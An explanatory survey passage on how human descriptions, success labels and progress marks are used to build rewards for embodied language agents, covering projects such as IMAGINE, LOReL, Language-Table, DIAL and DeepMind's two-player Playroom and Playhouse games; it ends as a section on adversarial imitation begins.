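# Human annotation of goal achievement for training embodied language agents

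## Why embodied agents need people to say whether a goal was reached

An embodied language agent is a program that follows instructions in ordinary language by perceiving and acting in a simulated or physical space. It may control a robot arm in a kitchen or a character in a computer game. If someone types "put the cup near me", the agent has to find the cup, carry it over and set it down somewhere that person would accept. To train the agent, researchers need a signal of whether it did what the person asked. The rules of chess provide such a signal, but most household instructions have no equivalent rules, so researchers have people watch recordings of the agent and describe what it did, judge whether it succeeded, or mark when it came closer to the goal. Researchers then train a neural network on these answers to provide the agent's reward.

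### How such an agent learns

An agent's behaviour comes from its policy, a rule that takes in everything the agent has observed so far and assigns a probability to each action it could take next. In practice, the policy is a neural network. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated playroom built at DeepMind, in which the policy receives small images and typed text. Fifteen times a second, it selects where to look, which way to move and whether to grab or release an object. An episode is one recorded stretch of this behaviour, usually including one or more instructions.

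Behavioural cloning trains the policy to predict what people did. Software records people carrying out instructions, and training minimises the average of −Σ ln π(aₜ | o≤ₜ) over the recordings, where aₜ is the person's action at step t, o≤ₜ is everything observed up to that step, and π is the probability the policy gave to that action. The formula does not measure success, so the policy copies people's clumsiness and lapses of attention along with their skill. Its mistakes also lead it into situations that no recording covers, where it makes more mistakes. In the worst case, the resulting gap between the policy's performance and people's grows with the square of the episode's length.

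In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts its policy towards actions that led to more reward. It can therefore learn from its own attempts, including how to recover from an error. But this only works if the agent sometimes succeeds. Abramson and colleagues point out that if an untrained agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator has to watch about a thousand episodes to see one success. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, when successes and failures are equally common, and only about 0.011 bits on average when one attempt in a thousand succeeds. Abramson and colleagues concluded that cloning should come first, and human evaluation second, once the agent is good enough for the verdicts to vary.

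That still leaves open where the reward comes from.

### What a program can check

A simulator stores the position of every object, so a programmer can write a success check as a condition on those positions. Abramson and colleagues wrote six tasks with checks of this kind to test their agents. For "lift an X", the agent had to raise an object of the right kind above one metre, and lifting the wrong kind ended the episode with a score of zero. For "put an X near a Y", the check passed as soon as any X came within one metre of any Y.

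Both thresholds settle something that English leaves open. A person who picks a ball off the floor and holds it at knee height has lifted it, but the program doesn't count it as lifted. The right height may also depend on the object, as DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team observed in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022). "Near" is no easier to define. The same team's *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) opens with the example of a request to set a cup down near someone. A reward for that request has to cover all the ways of phrasing and fulfilling it, ignore the colour of the cup, and reflect what the speaker means by "near".

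When people played the six scripted tasks without being told their scores, they often failed the programmed checks. They passed 93% of the episodes that asked them to lift something, 84% of those that asked them to go near something, and only 65% of those that asked them to put one thing near another. On the three question-answering tasks, they scored 85% for counting, 80% for saying whether an object was in the room, and 73% for naming a colour. None of these tasks takes much planning or dexterity. Abramson and colleagues noted that the players' sense of having finished a task did not always match the programmed definition. The scores don't separate failures caused by this mismatch from ordinary slips, but a check that fails people about a third of the time on "put this near that" is a questionable basis for teaching an agent what those words mean.

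Performance on scripted tasks is a mediocre guide to which agents people will find useful. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* compared several ways of ranking agents with the ranking from live sessions with people. The scripted-task ranking had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the live one, where 1 would mean an identical order. When people instead watched recordings and judged each one a success or a failure, the correlation was 0.81. Agents that DeepMind trained directly on scripted rewards did well on the scripted tasks but poorly with people.

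Mature benchmarks also have faulty success checks. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, audited the checks for 142 tasks in three recent robot benchmarks. A language model read each instruction alongside the code of its check, looked for situations where the two might disagree, and staged them in the simulator. A second model then judged the rendered images without seeing the code. The audit found 61 defects in 49 tasks, and two human annotators confirmed all of them. In 40 cases, the check accepted an episode that had not fulfilled the instruction. For example, a task to shake a bottle counted as complete once the bottle had risen three centimetres off the table. In the other 21, the check rejected a success, such as a stapler that was on its mat but turned by five degrees.

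Song and colleagues repaired the checks and scored the same robot runs again. Up to 9.1% of a policy's verdicts changed, but the policies ranked in the same order on all three benchmarks. Faulty checks are a bigger problem in training than in comparing policies, because an agent learns to do whatever earns reward. On a bell-clicking task, one policy's success rate fell from 95% to 20% after the repair, because its gripper had mostly been stopping in the air above the bell. A policy trained on the original check would have earned no extra reward for lowering the gripper further.

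Song and colleagues counted a verdict as correct if it matched the judgment of a person who reads the instruction and looks at the scene. Their repairs show that programmers can bring a check close to that standard when the task is fixed in advance. But an agent that takes instructions from the public has no fixed list of tasks. In DeepMind's instruction games, where one person gives another a task, players typed 320,144 different instructions and questions, and each kind would need its own check.

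Outside simulation, even position data is missing. In the simulated robot experiments in *World Models for Learning Dexterous Hand-Object Interactions from Human Videos* (2025), a script counted a grasp as successful if the wrist was within 20 centimetres of the object and contact lasted about a second. On the real robot, distance and contact were hard to measure automatically, so a person checked by eye whether the hand held the object securely.

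### Agents that learn from a partner's descriptions

Researchers who model how children learn address the missing reward differently. They build autotelic agents, which set their own goals instead of waiting for instructions. Such an agent still has to learn what goals exist and when it has reached one. In their work, it learns both from a partner who watches and describes what it has done.

The best-known example is IMAGINE, which Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, tested in a flat simulated world. Each scene holds three objects, among them animals, plants and furniture, and the agent can move around, grasp things, and make animals and plants grow by bringing them supplies. The world allows 256 goals, all of them short phrases such as "grasp red cat". Training runs as follows:

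1. The agent picks a goal from the phrases it knows and acts until the episode ends.
2. A simulated social partner, a program that plays the part of a watching caregiver, reads the final state and returns every sentence in its repertoire that is true of it, for instance "you grasp red door".
3. The agent drops the "you" and stores the rest as a new goal, paired with that final state as an example of success.
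4. Every goal it already knew that the partner did *not* mention becomes an example of failure for the same state.
5. A reward model learns from these pairs to output 1 or 0 for any state and any goal, and reinforcement learning trains the policy on its output.

The agent also invents goals by swapping words between phrases it knows, and uses the reward model to judge its attempts at them. Colas and colleagues kept 64 of the 256 goals for testing, and the partner never described these. Agents reached 76% of them on average when they could invent goals, and 51% when they could not. In a separate test, the reward model's F1 score, which penalises both missed successes and false alarms, fell from 0.98 on goals the partner had described to 0.64 on the rest.

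Descriptions have a practical advantage over instructions because a person can say what just happened without first knowing what the agent can do. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) gives another reason to use descriptions, which is that parents teach infants language largely by describing things to them. More recent work has extended self-chosen goals to agents built on large language models. For example, *MAGELLAN* (2025) predicts which goals in a large set such an agent would currently learn most from practising.

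The simulated partner in IMAGINE computes its sentences from the exact state of the world, so they are always true, and the same state always yields the same sentences. They arrive as soon as an episode ends and cost nothing. A person watching a recording may misread what happened, or may describe the same event as "moved the cup" one day and "put the mug by the sofa" the next. Human descriptions also arrive hours or weeks after the agent acted, and annotators must be paid.

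Because of the fourth step above, the partner also needs to list every true sentence. If the partner leaves one out, the agent records a success as a failure. A program can list them all, but a person asked what happened will usually give only one.

Colas and colleagues tested some of these departures. Goal invention began "half-way" through training, after 48,000 episodes, so a full run is about 96,000 episodes, far more than anyone would want to describe by hand. With the partner present in a random tenth of episodes, agents that invented goals did about as well on held-out goals as fully supervised agents that did not invent goals. They did better than that when the same amount of feedback was concentrated in the first tenth of training. One true and one false description per episode was also enough to match the fully supervised agents without invention. These results are encouraging about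 how much description a person would have to provide, but the experiments did not test the effect of inaccurate descriptions, because the partner was never wrong. Colas and colleagues left unreliable feedback to future work.

### What to ask an annotator

When people replace the simulated partner, someone has to decide what to ask them. Suppose an agent is given the instruction "put the cup near the armchair". It picks up the cup, drops it, picks it up again and leaves it on a shelf across the room.

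An annotator who is asked what happened might write "put the cup on the shelf". This hindsight description turns a failed attempt at one instruction into a successful example of another, which is valuable early in training, when an agent fails at nearly everything it is told to do. But the agent still has to work out for itself that the shelf was not near the armchair.

When the agent fails, the annotator answers no to the question of whether it succeeded. This success label records whether the agent carried out the speaker's instruction, and it provides the examples of failure that descriptions lack. But a single yes or no covers the whole episode, which may contain hundreds of actions, and the learner has to work out which of them mattered.

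Progress marks narrow that search. The annotator goes through the recording and marks progress when the agent picks up the cup, a mistake when it drops it, progress again at the second attempt, and probably a mistake at the shelf. These marks show roughly where the agent went right and wrong, but they may not show whether it fulfilled the instruction unless someone also asks the annotator that.

The remaining option is to ask annotators how far the agent got. A score of four out of ten would separate this episode from one in which the agent never touched the cup, whereas a yes-or-no label would be the same for both. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also criticizes yes-or-no results in robotics because they can hide partial progress, retries and outside help. But annotators need a common scale, and it is far from obvious how much a dropped cup should lower the score. Abramson and colleagues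 stored their raters' answers as "reward sketches", with a value for each frame, and then reduced each sketch to a yes-or-no label, counting it as a success if any frame's value passed a threshold.

### Balanced accuracy

Accuracy can be a misleading measure of how well a model reproduces people's judgments when most episodes have the same outcome. If 93 of 100 episodes succeed, a model that always outputs "success" is right 93% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of successes judged correctly and the share of failures judged correctly. The model in this example gets 100% of the successes and 0% of the failures right, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

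Suppose a second model recognises 80 of the 93 successes and 5 of the 7 failures. Its plain accuracy is lower, at 85%, but its balanced accuracy is about 79%. Only this second model could train an agent, because the first gives every episode the same reward, and the policy can't learn from that. The success rate in this example is close to the one in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, where annotators labelled as successful 93.27% of the episodes in which one person followed another's instruction.

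## Turning people's descriptions of behaviour into a reward

People who describe recordings supply only examples of success. If someone watches a robot arm pull a drawer out and writes "open the drawer", the description is true of that recording. A model trained only on such pairs could output "success" for everything without making a mistake on its training data. Researchers who want to learn a reward from descriptions therefore have to create examples of failure.

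Usually, a robot or simulated agent first records a stock of behaviour, good or bad. A person watches a clip and writes an instruction that it would have fulfilled, called a hindsight description. Researchers keep the clip and its instruction as a true pair, and make false pairs by matching clips with instructions written for other clips. They train a classifier to tell true pairs from false ones. The classifier then gives each new attempt at an instruction a score between 0 and 1, which is used as the reward.

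### Crowdsourced sentences for old robot recordings

Nair, Mitchell and colleagues built this pipeline for a physical robot in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (2021). They called it LOReL, for Language-conditioned Offline Reward Learning, where "offline" means that the learner uses existing recordings without further practice. Their robot was an arm over a desk with two drawers, a cabinet and some loose objects. The 3,000 recordings, each 50 steps long, came from another project in which the arm had been learning by trial and error. In many of them, the arm achieves nothing or achieves something by a roundabout route.

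Nair and colleagues put the recordings on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and collected two sentences for each. Annotators watched each video from three camera angles and summarised it as a command, such as "open the left drawer" rather than "opening the left drawer". If the arm tried to pick up a marker and failed, annotators had to describe something it had managed, such as "reach to the marker" or "grasp next to the marker". If it managed nothing, they could write "do nothing" or "wave the arm in the air". This rule keeps the true pairs accurate, since labelling a failed grasp "pick up the marker" would teach the classifier to reward failed grasps.

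There were 1,699 distinct sentences among the 6,000. Nair and colleagues discarded every episode that annotators had described as the robot doing nothing or had been unable to make out, which left 1,600 episodes. The discarded labels were the noisiest in the set because annotators had often written "do nothing" when they were unsure. When the researchers kept those episodes, the robot's average success rate in the final test was 26% instead of 66%.

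### What the classifier takes in

The classifier takes the first image of an episode, a later image, and a sentence. It needs the first image because most instructions are to change something. For example, a drawer that is open in the later image may have been open from the start.

In the notation of the paper, R(s₀, s, l) is the classifier's output for first image s₀, later image s and sentence l. Training minimises a cross-entropy loss,

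−E[log R(s₀, s_T, l)] − E[log(1 − R(s₀′, s_T′, l′))],

where the first average runs over true pairs, with s_T the last image of the episode, and the second over false ones. The loss is small when the output is near 1 for true pairs and near 0 for false pairs. A small pretrained language model, DistilBERT, turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers before it enters the classifier. Since DistilBERT learned from ordinary text, it gives similar numbers to "close" and "shut" even if no annotator ever wrote "shut".

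The classifier has no information about what happens between the two images, so it cannot judge "close the drawer slowly", as Nair and colleagues acknowledge. A more awkward case appears in their own data, where annotators wrote "open and close the drawer" 28 times and "open and close the left drawer" 25 times. In such clips, the drawer may be shut in both images.

True pairs were scarce with only 1,600 episodes, so on the robot Nair and colleagues counted any image from the first quarter of an episode, together with any image from the last quarter, as a true pair for its sentence. Some of these pairs are wrong, because a drawer may open only in the final few steps. Even so, average success fell from 66% to 32% without the extra pairs.

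### Free failures, and when they are wrong

LOReL makes false pairs by attaching mismatched instructions to clips, such as "open the left drawer" to a clip of the arm reaching for the stapler. These swapped-instruction negatives can be made without anyone watching the clips again, and *n* clips with one sentence each give *n* true pairs and *n*² − *n* mismatched ones. The method works because most clips don't fulfil most instructions. It also forces the classifier to use the sentence, since the same images count as a success under one sentence and a failure under another. In a simulated version of the experiment, dropping these negatives cut success from 56% to 27%.

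Most of these failures are easy to recognise, though. A learning agent usually comes close when it fails, so a clip in which the arm never went near the drawer is a poor model of its mistakes. The strict rule on near misses helps, because a clip that an annotator described as "reach to the marker" becomes a hard and useful failure when LOReL pairs it with "pick up the marker".

A swapped instruction is wrongly labelled a failure whenever the clip satisfies it. The most common reason is that annotators worded the same task differently. In the filtered data, 140 sentences read "open the left drawer" and 101 read "open left drawer". LOReL does not swap identical sentences but treats these two as different, so it can show the classifier a clip of the left drawer opening, with the sentence "open the left drawer", as a failure. The 1,600 episodes carry at most 3,200 sentences, so at least 3% of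 random swaps for "open the left drawer" are wrong for this reason alone. Vaguer sentences cause the same error, since "open the drawer", which annotators wrote 55 times, is true of every clip in which the left drawer opens.

A short calculation shows why the method survives this. Suppose that half the training pairs are true and the other half come from shuffling sentences among clips at random. The output that minimises the loss for clip *x* and sentence *l* is then

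R*(x, l) = P(l | x) / (P(l | x) + P(l)),

where P(l | x) is the chance that an annotator who watches *x* writes *l*, and P(l) is the chance of finding *l* on a randomly drawn clip. Say that a share *q* of all clips show the left drawer opening, and that annotators who see this choose one particular wording with probability *w*. Then P(l | x) = w and P(l) = qw, so R* = 1/(1 + q). The *w* has cancelled. However many ways people have of saying it, a drawer-opening clip scores about 0.95 if one clip in twenty shows that event, and a clip without it scores 0. If half of all clips showed it, the score would drop to 0.67, so swapped instructions do most harm in recordings that one behaviour dominates. Even then the successes outrank the failures. (LOReL's refusal to swap identical sentences makes the loss slightly smaller.) A classifier with 1,600 episodes will not reach this ideal output, but the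 errors at least don't push it towards the wrong ranking.

LOReL also makes false pairs by keeping the sentence and reversing the order of the images. A clip of a drawer opening becomes a clip of a drawer closing, still labelled "open the left drawer", and the classifier is trained to reject it. Without these pairs, it could learn to output success whenever the right object is in view. On the robot, removing them cut success at opening the left drawer from 90% to 30%, and at opening the right drawer from 40% to 0%. It made no difference for reaching the marker or the cabinet. It also made little difference in simulation (56% against 55%), probably because the scene was always the same and there was much more data.

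Reversing the images also produces wrong negatives for some instructions. If the arm pushes a stapler across the desk, "move the stapler" describes the images in either order. Yet success on that task was 50% with reversed pairs and zero without them. Ten trials per task is thin evidence, but it suggests that wrong negatives did less harm here than leaving out reversed pairs.

### From reward to action

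The classifier's output could serve as the reward in any reinforcement learning method. Nair and colleagues used it for planning instead. They had a second network, a dynamics model, which predicts the images that will follow if the robot takes a given series of actions. The dynamics model learns from recordings alone and needs no sentences. To carry out an instruction, the robot's software:

1. draws 48 random sequences of five actions;
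2. predicts the final image for each with the dynamics model;
3. scores that image with the classifier, against the first image of the episode and the instruction;
4. draws new sequences that resemble the best-scoring ones, for three rounds in all;
5. carries out the best sequence and starts again from the new position, up to 30 steps.

The robot succeeded in 66% of 50 trials over five instructions, with rates from 40% for the right drawer to 90% for the left. The success criteria were fairly lenient. A drawer started slightly open and had to move one inch, and moving the stapler any distance counted. Longer wording reduced success modestly, with 7 successes in 10 for a request to open "the small black and white drawer on the left fully".

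The simulated experiment was larger, but its sentences came from a script that compared the positions of objects before and after each episode, so it tests the classifier and the planner but reveals little about people's descriptions. After training on 50,000 episodes of random arm movements, the system succeeded in 56% of trials on six tasks. When nine volunteers rephrased the instructions as creatively as they liked ("spin nozzle left" for turning a faucet), the success rate was 46%, or 21% without the pretrained language model.

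LOReL outperformed behavioural cloning trained on the same random episodes by more than 25%. Cloning copies the recorded actions, which were random. LOReL uses the recordings only to learn which changes match which sentences, and works out the actions itself. The main argument for turning descriptions into a reward is that the recorded behaviour doesn't have to be good.

### Hundreds of thousands of descriptions, mostly for imitation

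The two projects below have the largest collections of human descriptions, but used them as instructions, without a reward model. Skilled people steered the robots, and the researchers trained policies to copy their steering when given the matching description.

Lynch and Sermanet (2020), in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, used about seven hours of "play", in which people steered a simulated arm around a desk and did whatever came to mind with its door, drawer, block and buttons. They cut the play into about ten million overlapping windows of one to two seconds and had annotators describe 10,000 of them. Annotators watched each clip on a loop, with its first and last frames beside it, and answered the question "How do I go from start to finish?" in a text box. Lynch and Sermanet provided only one box, though they had considered several to get more varied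 wording, because people struggle to find several ways of describing a simple movement and extra sentences for one clip use up money that could have bought descriptions of others.

An annotator could describe a video briefly, as "open the drawer", or in detail, saying that the hand moves ten centimetres to the right, grasps the handle and pulls. Lynch and Sermanet told annotators to describe only the main actions, as if instructing another person to produce a similar video. Randomly chosen windows of video often show only part of an action, and the descriptions include "slightly close your hand" and "do nothing" as well as "press the red button and then release it".

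When a window had no description, the policy took the window's last image as its goal, so nearly all of its practice at moving the arm needed no annotation. It fulfilled 68.6% of people's instructions across 18 tasks, compared with 20.0% for a policy that learned only from demonstrations recorded task by task, each with a description.

Lynch, Wahid and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Language*, extended this approach to real robots that pushed coloured blocks around a board, and released the data as Language-Table. Instead of describing random windows, each annotator watched an entire recording, about ten minutes long on the real robots, picked out 24 separate behaviours, marked where each began and ended, and wrote a command for each. Sixty-four annotators produced 414,798 described clips from the real robots and 181,020 from a simulator. Describing was still slower than recording, and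 when training began, annotated clips covered only 18% of the recorded hours, although there were sixteen times as many annotators as robots.

Letting annotators choose the clips made their sentences more like the commands people gave the robot. In testing, 84% of commands named an object or a place to aim for, compared with 83% of descriptions of self-chosen clips and only 47% of descriptions of random windows. Compound sentences ("do this, then that") made up 16% of the descriptions of random windows, but under 1% of both the test commands and the descriptions of self-chosen clips. The finished policy succeeded in 93.5% of trials on 20 instructions sampled at random from the 87,000 in its training data.

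Much of this work on imitation also applies to rewards. A clip paired with a hindsight description can train either a policy or a reward classifier, so Language-Table's sentences could train a classifier like LOReL's. Clips that an annotator has trimmed would suit that classifier particularly well, because their first and last images fall just before and just after the event. But the classifier also needs false pairs, in which the description doesn't match the clip. Imitation doesn't need them, so these projects had no reason to test how well their data could supply them. Because competent people steered the arms, the recordings also contain few of the failed attempts that a reward has to recognise. Nearly all the failures would have to come from pairing clips with the wrong instructions.

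### Stretching 2,800 described episodes to 80,000

When annotation is the slow step, people can describe a sample and a model can describe the rest. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*, with a method called DIAL. They had 80,000 recordings in which people steered a kitchen robot to carry out one of 551 stock commands, such as "pick water bottle". Two annotators described each of 2,800 recordings after seeing only the first and last frames. Their descriptions included details the stock commands left out, such as which of three cans the robot took.

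To label the other recordings, Xiao and colleagues adapted CLIP, a vision-language model that scores how well a text fits an image. They trained it on batches of 64 described episodes to match each sentence to its pair of frames. The 4,032 mismatched combinations in each batch are equivalent to swapped-instruction negatives. The adapted model then scored every recording against 18,719 candidate sentences, about half from annotators and half from the language model GPT-3. They attached the best-scoring sentences to each recording and trained a policy by behavioural cloning on the old and new labels together.

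The policy followed 60.0% of instructions that were not in its training data, compared with 42.5% for a policy trained only on the stock commands and human descriptions. Most of the gain was on instructions about position, such as picking up the can on the left. The model's access to the images was essential, as success fell to 30.0% when GPT-3 reworded the instructions without the images.

Many of the added labels were false. For a clip of the robot placing a green can in a white bowl, the model's ten best captions included some that called the can silver or blue, and one that called it a Red Bull can. Xiao and colleagues had people check samples of the captions, and varied how readily the system accepted them:

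| Captions accepted | Labels added | Labels correct | Success on new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 42.5% |
| Probability of at least 0.3 | 17,013 | 76.0% | 56.3% |
| Probability of at least 0.2 | 38,516 | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| Probability of at least 0.1 | 128,422 | 61.9% | 40.0% |
| Best one per recording | 80,000 | 68.0% | 50.0% |
| Best three per recording | 240,000 | 65.3% | 48.8% |
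| Best ten per recording | 800,000 | 57.0% | 35.0% |

Nearly a third of the labels used to train the best policy were wrong. At the two loosest settings, a probability of 0.1 or ten captions per recording, the policy did worse than with no added captions. Each policy had only about 80 trials, so the gap between 56.3% and 60.0% is three successes and could easily be luck, but the fall to 35.0% is harder to attribute to luck.

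A reward might not tolerate the same error rate as imitation. In imitation, even a false caption is paired with a movement that a skilled person made. If a clip of someone picking up a green can is captioned "pick up the silver can", a policy trained on it learns the wrong colour but still learns how to pick up a can. A reward model trained on the same pair would reward the agent for taking the wrong can, and the agent would then seek out that reward. Xiao and colleagues did not test DIAL with reinforcement learning.

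### How robot recordings get their captions now

In 2022, Xiao and colleagues found that CLIP was far less accurate without their 5,600 human descriptions, and so was the same network trained on those descriptions alone. General-purpose vision-language models have since become good enough to caption robot video without special training. Figure's *Helix*, a model for humanoid robots announced in February 2025, learned from about 500 hours of recordings for which a vision-language model had written the instructions. Figure prompted that model to say what instruction would have produced the action in the clip, which is nearly the question Lynch and Sermanet had asked people. In *Scaling Robot Policy Learning via Zero-Shot Labeling with Foundation Models*, Blank, Reuss and colleagues (2025) labelled long, unsorted recordings automatically, citing the expense of human-written instructions.

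The models still need some guidance. *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (Kuramshin, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to split demonstrations into smaller steps and label each one. Prompting it to divide the video directly gave poor results. It did better when it first listed the likely steps from the original instruction and the opening image, then found when each one began and ended. Policies trained on the extra labels performed better on unfamiliar tasks.

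Models also write more descriptions than people were asked to write. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Instruct Your Robot*, had a model write four captions for each of more than a million robot clips, covering the motion, the layout of the scene, the posture of the arm and the purpose of the step. No single kind of caption was best for every task. When a small additional model chose which kind to give the policy, success on simulated kitchen tasks rose by five percentage points. Besides the images, the captioning model was given the existing task label and a list of the objects present.

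The largest case so far is *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). Its first training stage used over 100,000 hours of recordings from hand-held grippers. Software cut the recordings into segments of equal length, and a vision-language model described how the gripper and objects changed in each, finishing the whole set in about two weeks. People helped annotate the data for the second stage, in which the policy learned from the kind of commands users give. They marked where clips began and ended in over 7,200 hours of robot recordings, and a model then wrote the instructions. For over 1,000 further hours, people both marked the clips and wrote the instructions.

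Models now write most of the captions, while people mark where each action begins and ends and write a smaller set of commands in natural phrasing. All of these systems train their policies by imitation, which DIAL showed can work even when many captions are false, so their success is only weak evidence that model captions are accurate enough to define a reward.

### One clip, two describers

Unlike these annotators, the simulated partner in IMAGINE lists every true sentence about the final state of the world. In a clip from LOReL's simulated table, for example, an arm facing a drawer, a faucet and two mugs might pull the drawer open and nudge the white mug slightly to the left on the way.

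LOReL's labelling script compares positions before and after the robot acts, so it would write "open the drawer and move the white mug left" if both had moved. One person would probably write "open the drawer", and another "pull the drawer out". Neither would mention the mug, and annotators following Lynch and Sermanet's instructions would be right to leave it out. People also use phrases the script lacks, like "slightly" or "a little bit". Language-Table's 414,798 descriptions of real robots contain 119,959 different sentences, all about eight blocks on a board.

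Varied wording does little damage to a classifier, as the calculation above showed, but omissions are more serious. IMAGINE counts any unmentioned goal as a failure, so with a human partner it would mislabel the nudged mug every time. Swapping instructions causes the same error only when the draw happens to pair "move the white mug left" with this clip.

The formula for R* shows roughly how large the error is. Suppose the white mug moves left in 10% of clips. In half of those it is the main event, and annotators write this sentence 40% of the time. In the other half it is a side effect, and they write it 2% of the time. P(l) is then 0.021. A classifier that can distinguish the two situations would output 0.95 for the first and 0.49 for the second, although the mug has moved left in both, because it has learned to predict whether a person would *mention* the event.

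For some purposes that is an improvement. Someone who asks for the mug to be moved may not want the drawer opened as well, and this reward would favour an attempt that leaves the drawer shut. But if the question is whether the agent did what it was told, 0.49 is wrong, and more descriptions of the same kind would not correct it, because the next annotator will leave out the mug too. Someone has to show a person the instruction and the clip and ask whether the agent did what the instruction said.

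## Two-person instruction games: people set the tasks and people carry them out

DeepMind recorded pairs of people in a simulated room, where one person gave an instruction and watched the other try to carry it out. Each recording comes with an instruction that one person meant the other to follow, so nobody has to describe it afterwards and supply a purpose that the agent may never have had.

### One game in the Playroom

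The first games took place in the Playroom, the simulated room used in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*. For every game, software builds a new L-shaped room with two to four pieces of furniture, up to eight wall shelves, and four to twelve small objects, such as mugs, rubber ducks and toy trains, in ten possible colours. Two players steer robot figures around the room with keyboard and mouse. Each player sees the room from their own figure's viewpoint and can type messages to the other.

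DeepMind called the players the setter and the solver. A game runs as follows:

1. The setter's screen shows a prompt, such as "Ask the other player to lift something", sometimes with a modifier, such as "Try to refer to objects by colour".
2. The setter looks around the room, makes up an instruction that fits the prompt, and types it. This takes 26 seconds on average.
3. The solver, who can't see the prompt, reads the instruction and tries to carry it out, which takes another 28 seconds.
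4. The setter watches, and presses a key to end the game when satisfied, or when sure that the solver will not succeed, for instance after an obvious mistake. Otherwise the game stops after two minutes.

Some prompts call for a question instead, such as asking the solver to count something. Abramson and colleagues report 24 base prompts, though their appendix lists the wording of only 17, along with ten modifiers.

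The setter chooses the goal and is the first to judge whether the solver reached it. In one game, a setter with the "lift" prompt looked at a red toy aeroplane and typed "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver went to the table and lifted a blue keyboard beside it. Abramson and colleagues counted the game as a success because the keyboard also fitted the instruction. But the setter had probably meant the aeroplane, and might have judged the attempt differently from someone who had only the typed instruction to judge by.

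The recording also lacks the setter's verdict. The same key press ends a game whether the solver has succeeded or failed, so it shows only when the setter had seen enough. To get verdicts, Abramson and colleagues had annotators watch the recordings later.

DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team noticed in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* that human setters give somewhat easier instructions when the solver is a less competent agent. A weak agent's success rate in live games therefore makes it look better than it is.

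### The recordings

DeepMind recruited contractors as players through Google's internal labelling platform and paid them a fixed hourly rate. Setters and solvers sat in separate groups so that they could not see each other's screens or talk, and nobody knew who their partner was. Players swapped roles with their partner every half hour and got a new partner every hour.

Participants played 610,608 games, averaging 55 seconds each, and the researchers set aside a tenth for validation. Abramson and colleagues describe the games as about two years of interaction, whereas DeepMind wrote "more than a year" in its announcement of *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*. The games total about 9,300 hours, or 1.06 years, so the two figures agree if the first counts each player's time separately.

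The setters' 320,144 different messages averaged 7.5 words. Abramson and colleagues count each message as a different task, even when two mean the same thing, such as "lift the plane" and "pick up the plane." But the same words can require quite different actions in another room.

A year later, the team moved to the Playhouse, which has several adjoining rooms, such as a living room, a pantry and a bathroom. The team used the new recordings to train an agent called MIA (Multimodal Interactive Agent). *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes both the recordings and the agent.

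| | Playroom (2020) | Playhouse (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 610,608 | 310,075 |
| Length of an episode | 55 seconds on average | 5 minutes |
| Total recorded time | 1.06 years | 2.94 years |
| Instructions per episode | Usually one | About four |
| Different instructions | 320,144 | 778,808 |
| Who chose the kind of task | Nearly always a prompt | A prompt or the setter |

In the new free-form games, setters could ask for anything they thought resembled the prompted tasks. One setter told the solver to use any object to knock a tennis ball off a stool so that the ball rolled near the clock. The team also kept the prompts because it expected that setters given only free play would fall into a few habits and skip simple skills, such as naming objects, that people take for granted but an agent has to learn. With a fixed script, on the other hand, the researchers would have had to think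 of every task themselves.

### Why imitation comes before feedback

Abramson and colleagues began with cloning because yes-or-no verdicts reveal so little about an agent that nearly always fails. The general limit comes from information theory. If B is the agent's behaviour in an episode and Y is the label, the information that the label carries about the behaviour is at most the label's entropy:

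I(B; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | B) ≤ H(Y).

For a yes-or-no label and an agent that succeeds with probability *p*, the entropy in bits is

H(Y) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At a success rate of 0.1%, the two terms are 0.0100 and 0.0014, which add up to the 0.011 bits given earlier. At 50%, the total is one bit, as much as about 88 labels can carry at 0.1%. With 55-second episodes, an annotator at the 0.1% rate would watch over 15 hours of video, on average, before giving a "yes". Above 50%, the limit falls again, to 0.36 bits for people's own games, which annotators judged successful 93% of the time.

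Annotators could instead compare two failures and pick the better one. Abramson and colleagues thought training would still stall early on, when improvements are too small for a person to notice, and that this method would need many more rounds of feedback.

They also had a more general reason to expect slow progress, from a result in reinforcement learning called the performance difference lemma. It gives the gap between a skilled person's average return, V^π*, and the agent's, V^π:

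V^π* − V^π = Σₛ π*(s) Σₐ [π*(a | s) − π(a | s)] Q^π(s, a).

Here π*(s) is how often the person is in situation *s*, π*(a | s) and π(a | s) are the probabilities that the person and the agent choose action *a* there, and Q^π(s, a) is the return the agent would get by taking that action and then continuing with its own choices. The formula weights situations only by how often the person is in them. For a request to put a robot on the bed, these situations include standing at the bed with the robot in hand. An untrained agent almost never gets that far, so it receives no feedback on what to do there. But the gap disappears if the agent chooses actions with the same probabilities as the person in those situations, and recordings of people show which actions they chose.

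MIA's developers also had a practical reason, as they expected people to be more willing to keep playing with an agent that already showed some competence.

The argument is convincing for yes-or-no labels and an untrained policy, but it doesn't cover every kind of annotation. A hindsight description of a failed attempt can give far more than one bit of information, because the annotator chooses among thousands of sentences instead of two answers. The agent's initial competence can also come partly from pretraining. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent for video games that starts from a pretrained Gemini model, so it understands images and language before it plays. Even so, recordings of people made up most of its training data by volume, and the Playhouse was one of its training environments.

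### A reward for behaving like a person

Cloning is little help once a mistake has put the agent in a situation that no recording covers. Abramson and colleagues adapted generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) to train the agent on its own attempts without asking anyone to judge them.

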